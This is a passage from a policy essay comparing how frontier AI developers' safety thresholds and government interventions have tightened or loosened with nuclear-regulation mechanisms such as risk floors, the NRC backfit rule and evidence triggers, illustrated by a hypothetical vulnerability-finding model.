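Another argument for the rewrite was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, if doing so meant expensive safeguards or a pause. The threshold for automated AI research provides a rough test of this argument, because Anthropic has since declared that threshold met under rules that make the consequences less burdensome.

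Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the rate at which models improve. Doubling that rate is different from doubling how much each researcher gets done. If a year of ordinary progress is equivalent to using 9 times as much computing power, the rate has doubled when one year brings two years' worth of progress, an 81-fold (9 × 9) gain.

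In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report. In the example, that would produce a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to be confident whether the true factor was above or below 2, but most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed that threshold.

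Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. In its first filing for investors, on 26 October, it said that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. A week later, it amended the filing to warn that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, although it was uncertain. The next day, in a second amendment, it declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

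This fits the theory that companies are more candid about crossing a threshold when the consequences are less burdensome. Under the old policy, Anthropic kept concluding that its models hadn't crossed the threshold, though this became harder to establish. Under the new one, it declared a threshold met before its current models had clearly reached it. But there are other explanations. The models had improved, and a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it hides a serious risk from investors.

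The trade-off for this candour is that the threshold now requires less of Anthropic. Reaching it commits the company to more security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development, better tests and, in some cases, outside review, but not to stopping or slowing down. If crossing a threshold triggers an expensive duty, someone other than the developer needs to decide whether a model has crossed it. Otherwise the developer will be tempted to keep finding that it hasn't.

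### A delay that no rule required

On 30 November 2026, less than three weeks after that declaration, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

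Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a significantly better model to help develop the next one. Amodei thinks the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days, which is at least four times as long.

The delay is evidence that limits haven't simply loosened. Anthropic weakened its promises in February, but they didn't require the delay it made in November. The delay also went further than the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected a month earlier, when he read the company's filing as meaning that it wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). It may even have cost Anthropic little. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, although a share price can rise for many reasons.

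In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company pushes others to go faster by competing at the frontier. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that it was not a safe AI lab.

Anthropic's six-week delay was a case-by-case decision. The company didn't publish what level of security would trigger a delay or end one, so outsiders can't predict whether it would delay again if a rival were further ahead.

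### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated the risk that remained after safeguards. It could release a model only if that rating was "medium" or lower, and continue developing it only if the rating was "high" or lower. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI instead rates a model's abilities and judges whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe danger and added the clause on competitors described earlier. The new version depends more openly on OpenAI's judgment of which safeguards are good enough, but it isn't necessarily weaker, since both versions allow the release of a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards are good enough.

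"Critical" is the top rating in OpenAI's 2025 framework. In cybersecurity, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before release. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

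OpenAI has given GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra a Critical rating and has released both. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two models broke into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, but the institute thinks the results support the Critical rating.

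The release doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI broke its rules, because the framework allows a Critical model to be released once its safeguards are strong enough. The institute tested the models with the safeguards off, so it measured what they can do, not the residual risk to the public. That risk depends on how often attackers can get past the safeguards, and at $168 an attempt, an attacker who did get past them could afford to try many targets. Models rated Critical are now on sale because OpenAI decided they were safe enough. Three years earlier, in 2023, a reader could easily have taken "Critical" to mean a model that nobody would be able to buy.

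The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on what others did. Anthropic took the same position on competitors a year later. In September 2025, Google DeepMind kept its commitments conditional but added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and extended its safety reviews to some large internal uses of AI.

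### Government intervention without a published standard

In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of American technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

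Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration is, in practice, licensing AI models. A licensing system normally specifies what applicants have to show, but in November 2026 The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was still refusing to publish details of how it tests models.

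Officials may have good reasons for some secrecy, since a detailed list of dangerous capabilities could help attackers and any published test might be out of date within months. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish the level of risk it won't accept, or the steps a company can take to get a model restored. Without that information, developers can't design a model to meet the government's standard, and outsiders can't tell whether the models came back after 19 days because Anthropic had fixed something, officials had overestimated the danger, or the two sides had made a deal.

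Under an informal system, limits could still keep tightening without loosening. According to Devanney, the regulator insisted on filters for British reactors partly because other companies had already complied. If OpenAI can limit a release when officials ask, officials may expect the next company to do the same. So far, though, the strictest American intervention lasted less than three weeks.

European, Californian and New York laws have turned some voluntary practices into legal duties. Williams and Freund note that the companies' own frameworks served as a model for these laws. But the laws still let developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

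These rules may also discourage ambitious promises, because New York will penalise large developers that break their own frameworks. Anthropic already keeps the compliance framework for its legal duties separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Which pattern fits best?

Limits on frontier AI have tightened in some areas and loosened in others. They have tightened most clearly on disclosure, where companies and legislatures have both added requirements and mostly kept them. Anthropic has also kept its main existing safeguards, but it has weakened its promises about more dangerous future models or made them more conditional. Those promises would have mattered most as models improved.

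Loosening under competition describes the companies better. All three developers have made some safeguards depend on what their rivals do, and Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping the implied pause. Competition doesn't explain every change, since some of the earlier ones dealt with tests that worked badly. The November delay also shows that the companies haven't become less careful in every respect. The American government's conduct since June fits the third pattern, abrupt intervention without a stated limit.

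This is weak evidence that limits on AI will not keep tightening in the long run, because for most of the period since 2023 no AI regulator could refuse permission as nuclear regulators can. The European Commission gained something close to that power only in August 2026, and the Commerce Department has used a similar power against one company.

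## Rules that could stop limits from drifting in either direction

A regulator with the power to block AI models might tighten its requirements year after year, while developers that set their own limits can loosen them whenever a rival catches up. Rules about how limits may change could make both kinds of drift harder. Most experience with such rules comes from nuclear power, where they have had mixed results.

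### A floor below which nobody has to do more

The simplest way to limit an open-ended duty to reduce risk is to set a level of risk at which it stops. A British government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton proposed this for nuclear power in November 2025. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) says that the duty to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) sometimes works as a ratchet, requiring ever lower risks even when the benefits are negligible.

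Britain already has a weak floor. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) starts from the risk that British regulators regard as broadly acceptable, 1 in a million a year. On the linear no-threshold model, each sievert of radiation raises a person's risk of fatal cancer by 5 percentage points, so a risk of 1 in a million corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts. If people outside the site receive less than that in a year, ONR inspectors are supposed to stop pressing for improvements. But the law still obliges the operator to make any reasonably practicable improvement, and Fingleton found that regulators and operators both treat the figure as a target.

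The air filters that Devanney complained about show how little this floor achieves. Devanney says the regulator insisted on them even though the dose was already well below the floor. The taskforce also criticises filters on the same reactor design, though it lists fewer places for them than he does.

The Fingleton taskforce would reverse the presumption by having the government direct the Office for Nuclear Regulation to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as already "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". It considered a safe harbour with no exceptions but preferred a presumption, which would probably still let an inspector insist on a very cheap fix. It also wants the government, not the regulators, to define the level and review it periodically.

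The UK government accepted the idea in principle but chose a slower route. In March, its *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised that an expert panel would define the terms by June. Regulators would then revise their guidance, and the government would step in only if that didn't work. By the end of September, the definitions were more than 90 days late. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that a think tank found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations. It is not yet known whether the stronger floor would hold.

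The level of the floor is also open to dispute. The taskforce and the government both call 0.02 millisieverts too cautious, because the average person in Britain receives over a hundred times as much from other sources. That comparison doesn't show whether the next reduction is worth its cost. If the government raised the floor to 0.3 millisieverts, the most that international advisers recommend planning for from a single source, the yearly risk at the floor would be 15 in a million. A government that wants more reactors could let the floor drift upwards, as regulators let the old duty drift down.

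The United States tried a floor earlier and abandoned it. In 1985 Congress told the NRC to write criteria for exempting waste with very little radioactivity from regulation. The NRC did so in 1986, and in July 1990 it extended the idea to everything it regulates, under the name "below regulatory concern". According to the NRC (1993), public concern led it to open talks with affected groups and then to suspend the policy. It ended the talks in December 1991 because it couldn't get all the groups to take part, and in 1992 Congress revoked both the 1986 and 1990 policies. The NRC kept its power to exempt materials case by case.

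The American policy went further than the British proposal because it could have released some materials from normal controls altogether. Under the British proposal, a plant would stay fully regulated but would no longer have to reduce its risk further, which the public may find easier to accept. Congress asked for the American floor and abolished it seven years later, so even a floor based on a sound calculation can fail if people haven't agreed to it.

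### Making the regulator justify each new requirement

The American backfit rule is meant to restrain a regulator who keeps adding requirements above a floor, which the floor itself doesn't do. A backfit is a new or changed requirement for a nuclear plant that the NRC has already licensed or approved.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described how backfits worked before 1985. Individual NRC offices raised safety concerns, and utilities believed they had to resolve these concerns to get permission to operate. The NRC didn't analyze costs and benefits in detail in these cases, and it later found that some of the changes hadn't made plants safer. NRC staff also couldn't agree on what counted as a backfit.

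The NRC tightened the rule in October 1985. Under the current text in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, the agency must carry out a "systematic and documented analysis" before imposing a backfit. It may impose one only if the change would substantially increase overall protection and the increase justifies the cost. Indirect costs count too, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule.

Suppose a new pump would cost $20 million at a plant with 20 years left to run, and a severe accident there would cause $200 billion in damage. If the pump cut the yearly chance of an accident by 1 in 100,000, it would prevent $40 million in expected damage over those 20 years, and the NRC could probably require it. The NRC couldn't require a pump that cut the yearly chance by only 1 in a million, because it would prevent only $4 million in expected damage.

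The rule has two exceptions. Under its guidelines, the NRC does not have to show that the benefit of a change justifies the cost if the change brings a plant into compliance with existing requirements or is needed for "adequate protection" of the public.

A federal appeals court barred the NRC from considering cost when it decides how much protection is adequate. The Union of Concerned Scientists had argued that the NRC could never consider costs when deciding on a backfit. The court disagreed in a 1987 opinion published by Justia, but it struck down the NRC's 1985 rule because the NRC could have used costs to set the level of adequate protection. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the court upheld the new version, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

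This gives the rule two tiers. A plant that falls short of adequate protection has to improve whatever the cost, but the regulator can require improvements beyond that level only if it shows they are worth the money. However, the NRC decides where adequate protection ends, so it can avoid the cost test by classing a change as necessary for adequate protection. In a rule on inspection and testing, for example, it classed one change this way and so needed no backfit analysis for it. The NRC may well have been right, but an operator who disagreed couldn't point to a failed cost-benefit test.

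The NRC can also pass the test with a qualitative argument. According to an NRC list of its decisions, it justified part of a 2011 rule on emergency planning this way because better planning reduces people's exposure without changing the chance of an accident. When a plant's operator asks permission to change something, the NRC can also make its approval depend on a new requirement that the operator didn't ask for. The NRC calls this "forward fitting" and distinguishes it from backfitting.

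It is hard to say how much money the rule has saved, because most of the rise in construction costs came before it and American utilities ordered hardly any reactors afterwards. The rule also didn't stop operators from applying ALARA ever more strictly, probably because they often tightened their own practice without a formal requirement.

An AI regulator could apply a similar rule to models that are already in training or on sale. That would spare developers from retraining a model for a trivial gain. But if the original requirements were too weak, it would also make them harder to strengthen.

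### Counting the risks of delay

A regulator with a duty to count the risks of delay couldn't treat refusal as risk-free. Fingleton applies this to the gas power that nuclear would replace. One of the two reactors at Hinkley Point C in England should produce about 12 terawatt-hours a year, which could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions from gas plants, along with the air pollution. The ONR can't consider these benefits when it judges a particular reactor. Fingleton wouldn't change that, but would have the government consider them when it defines tolerable risk for the whole sector.

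The government went further and promised a law that would let the ONR itself consider climate, economic growth and national security. This would make the trade-off easier to see in each case. It would also let an inspector excuse a weakness in one reactor because the country needs electricity, which is harder to do when someone else sets the standard in advance.

The taskforce also proposed what it calls a portfolio view of risk. At present each operator has a legal duty to reduce only the risks it controls. If a dockyard delays safety work, submarines may be less safe at sea, but nobody is responsible for the combined risk. Fingleton wants the Ministry of Defence to manage the combined risk for nuclear weapons and submarines, and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority to manage it for the clean-up of old sites. The deadline is the end of 2027, so there are no results yet. The proposal doesn't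 cover new power stations, where the comparison with gas matters most.

Any such calculation depends on what would replace the delayed reactor, because delay leads to far more deaths if the replacement is gas than if it is wind. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026) that the British reforms never compare nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. If they are right, the government has counted the risks of delay without considering whether something other than gas could replace the reactor.

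### Letting evidence move a limit both ways

Even a scheduled review can push limits in one direction. When the ONR's predecessor updated its safety principles in 2006, it lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk from radiation had hardly changed. Operators who had voluntarily reduced doses thus helped create a stricter target for everyone. To prevent this, reviewers could consider only new evidence about harm or cost, not how well companies had done against the old limit.

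The default when a review is late also matters. The British definitions of tolerable risk were late, so the old target stayed in force. Delay favours strictness if a requirement continues until someone changes it, and laxity if it expires unless someone renews it. For AI, it might make sense to let paperwork requirements expire automatically but keep safeguards against irreversible harm until they have been reviewed.

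A rule with an evidence trigger takes effect only once a specified condition is met, so it doesn't need a date. The legal scholars Winter and Bullock recommend such rules in their essay *Radical Optionality* (2026). They would also let agencies, not legislatures, define which models a law covers. Their example is a Californian bill, vetoed by Governor Newsom in 2024, that would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its most advanced system. If the bill had become law, changing the $100 million threshold would have required a new law.

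Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the $100 million figure to assure start-ups that the rules wouldn't one day cover them. An agency could have updated the figure much faster, but start-ups would then have had less assurance. A law could allow some faster updates and still give start-ups some assurance by letting the agency move a threshold only within fixed bounds.

Triggers in AI policy mostly add safeguards when a model becomes more capable, but they could also remove them. Suppose a developer has to filter questions about biology. A rule might require the developer to strengthen the filter if outside testers get past it in more than 5% of attempts, and allow the developer to narrow the filter if a year of records shows that it blocks almost nobody except students and doctors. Writing both conditions in advance makes it harder for the developer or the regulator to change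 the standard after seeing the results.

### Who should set the limit

Fingleton says the British regulatory system "punishes failure but cannot reward success", which resembles Crawford's account of blame. He proposes a commission to make the final decision on major nuclear questions after hearing regulators, industry and others in public. It would have five full-time members. The chief nuclear inspector would preside, and the prime minister would appoint the independent members. According to Linklaters' *UK nuclear regulatory reform*, the commission would also have secondary duties to promote speed and keep costs down.

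The government plans a narrower version that would settle disputes the existing regulators can't resolve. The plan needs a new law first. Until then, the ONR is coordinating the other regulators, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). The ONR supports the plan, but World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports the Environment Agency's warning that finding enough nuclear experts will be critical. *Time to stop talking and start acting*, a response from the trade union Prospect, argues that merging regulators would cause its own delays and that regulation isn't the industry's greatest problem.

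The commission would reduce the bias Fingleton describes only if its members were held accountable for both kinds of error. The chief inspector would still get most of the blame for an accident. The prime minister's appointees might lean toward leniency, because the government has publicly committed itself to building reactors. The taskforce ran into this problem when it considered moving the ONR to another department, and it made no recommendation.

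A similar body for AI would have to be independent of developers and of any ministry whose main job is to promote the industry. It could publish an annual account of the harm from systems it approved and the benefits lost from those it delayed. The estimate of lost benefits would be rough, but without it the body would hear mostly about accidents.

### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

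Winter and Bullock's wider proposal, radical optionality, is to avoid heavy rules on AI for now while the government learns how to regulate it well. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody can predict how, that government will eventually have to oversee it, and that building the capacity to do so takes years. Waiting for certainty would therefore mean starting too late, and detailed rules written now would probably be wrong.

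They want developers to report test results and security measures to the government, and outside auditors to check them later. They would protect employees who report serious dangers, fund government testing, help companies guard their models against theft, and pay enough to hire experts. They think governments should spend almost without limit on this, and consider money well spent even on a measure with a 95% chance of being useless and a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history.

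If a small chance of improving the outcome justifies almost any public spending, as Winter and Bullock argue, it might also justify rules that slow AI companies down. They reply that slowing AI has dangers too, because more capable systems and a richer society might prevent other catastrophes. So their case for treating public spending and slower AI development so differently depends on their view that new technology usually turns out well.

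Some of the programme already exists. California's law and the EU's Code of Practice require developers to disclose information, and Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much funding as the United States gives its equivalent. But even a very light rule can disappear when the government changes. The Biden administration's plan to make developers report to the federal government lapsed after President Trump revoked the order behind it, although Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

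Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that a government with more capacity will use it badly, so they don't propose wider emergency powers. They cite the US government's treatment of Anthropic in a contract dispute as an example of abuse. But even a well-informed government needs legal power to stop a dangerous release, and Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. Without a conditional rule already in place, officials might use whatever power is available, as they did with export controls in June 2026.

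### One release under all six rules

The invented model discussed earlier can find 1,000 serious software flaws. If the developer releases it to everyone at once, attackers can use 300 of them. If maintainers get it three months early, attackers can use 100. If the developer withholds it from everyone, attackers find 200 with other tools. In this example, each flaw attackers use does $1 million of damage, and the developer wants to release the model immediately.

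A rule like the American backfit rule would make the regulator justify each restriction separately:

| Possible requirement | Damage prevented | Cost to developer and users | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give maintainers the model three months early | $200 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Extend early access to six months | $20 million | $50 million | No |
| After three months, keep it from the public permanently | $80 million | $500 million | No |

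The regulator would require a delay of only three months. But if each flaw did $3 million of damage, the extra three months would prevent $60 million of damage and pass the test. The developer has a reason to exaggerate its lost sales, and the regulator could avoid the test by calling the longer delay necessary for adequate protection.

A floor would excuse the developer from further safeguards once the added risk was small enough. Releasing the model after three months leads to $100 million less damage than there would be without the model, so the release would fall below any floor that counts net harm. The developer could then refuse to check its customers' identities, even if the checks would cost only $1 million and keep attackers from using another 30 flaws. A floor that counted only damage done with the model's help would avoid this problem, but the developer would have to work out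 which attacks the model had helped.

If the regulator had to count the risks of delay, it couldn't just withhold the model and report that nobody had misused it, because attackers would still use 200 flaws. The developer could abuse the same duty by claiming that attackers would find 400 flaws anyway, which would make immediate release look like an improvement. The regulator should therefore compare immediate release with both a complete ban and early access for maintainers. Immediate release is worse than early access, however many flaws attackers could find without the model.

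With an evidence trigger, the developer could release the model once maintainers had fixed 900 of the flaws, whether that took six weeks or five months. If criminals later got past the model's safeguards, the developer would have to restrict access again. A competing software company might delay the release by slowly fixing the flaws in its own software, so the rule would need a latest date for allowing the release. The developer might also pad the list with flaws that are easy to fix.

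An independent body could check that list and decide who counts as a maintainer. It would need members who understand both small volunteer projects and large software companies, or the large companies might get access first. The developer could also overwhelm the body with technical evidence that only its own staff can interpret.

Radical optionality would require the developer to tell the government what the model can do and let official testers examine it before release, though not necessarily to delay the release. Winter and Bullock point out that releasing a model like Claude Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal in April 2026, even though it might have done significant harm. Reporting is also risky, because an intelligence agency that learned about 1,000 unfixed flaws might want to keep some of them open for spying. The law could require officials to report every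 flaw to the maintainers of the affected software.

### Which rules could work before the estimates improve

| Rule | Guards mainly against | Risk estimate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Excess | The total or added risk |
| Backfit test | Excess | The reduction from each new requirement |
| Counting the risks of delay | Excess | The risk with and without the technology |
| Evidence triggers | Both, if they can also relax a rule | Often none, if they use direct measurements |
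| Independent body | Both, if it answers for both errors | None to set it up, but some for its decisions |
| Radical optionality | Excess now and laxity later | None at first |

The three rules that guard mainly against excess all depend on risk estimates. For software flaws, a regulator could make rough estimates and check them against later attacks. For loss of control over an AI system, the estimates don't exist, so the result would depend on who has the burden of proof. A backfit rule puts that burden on the regulator, who couldn't show a substantial benefit, so it would block nearly every new safeguard against loss of control. Exempting catastrophic risks from the benefit test, as the NRC does for adequate protection, would solve this, but a regulator might then describe every risk as catastrophic.

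Triggers can take effect sooner because testers can count fixed flaws or successful attacks on a filter. Somebody still has to decide how many are too many, and that decision would be easier to defend if it came from a body that doesn't sell the model.

The nuclear rules do little about a developer that weakens its own safeguards, but a backfit test applied in reverse might help. Before dropping a safeguard, the developer would have to show an outside body that the safeguard achieves little for its cost, or that something else now provides the same protection. California already requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks, but no outside body has to approve it.
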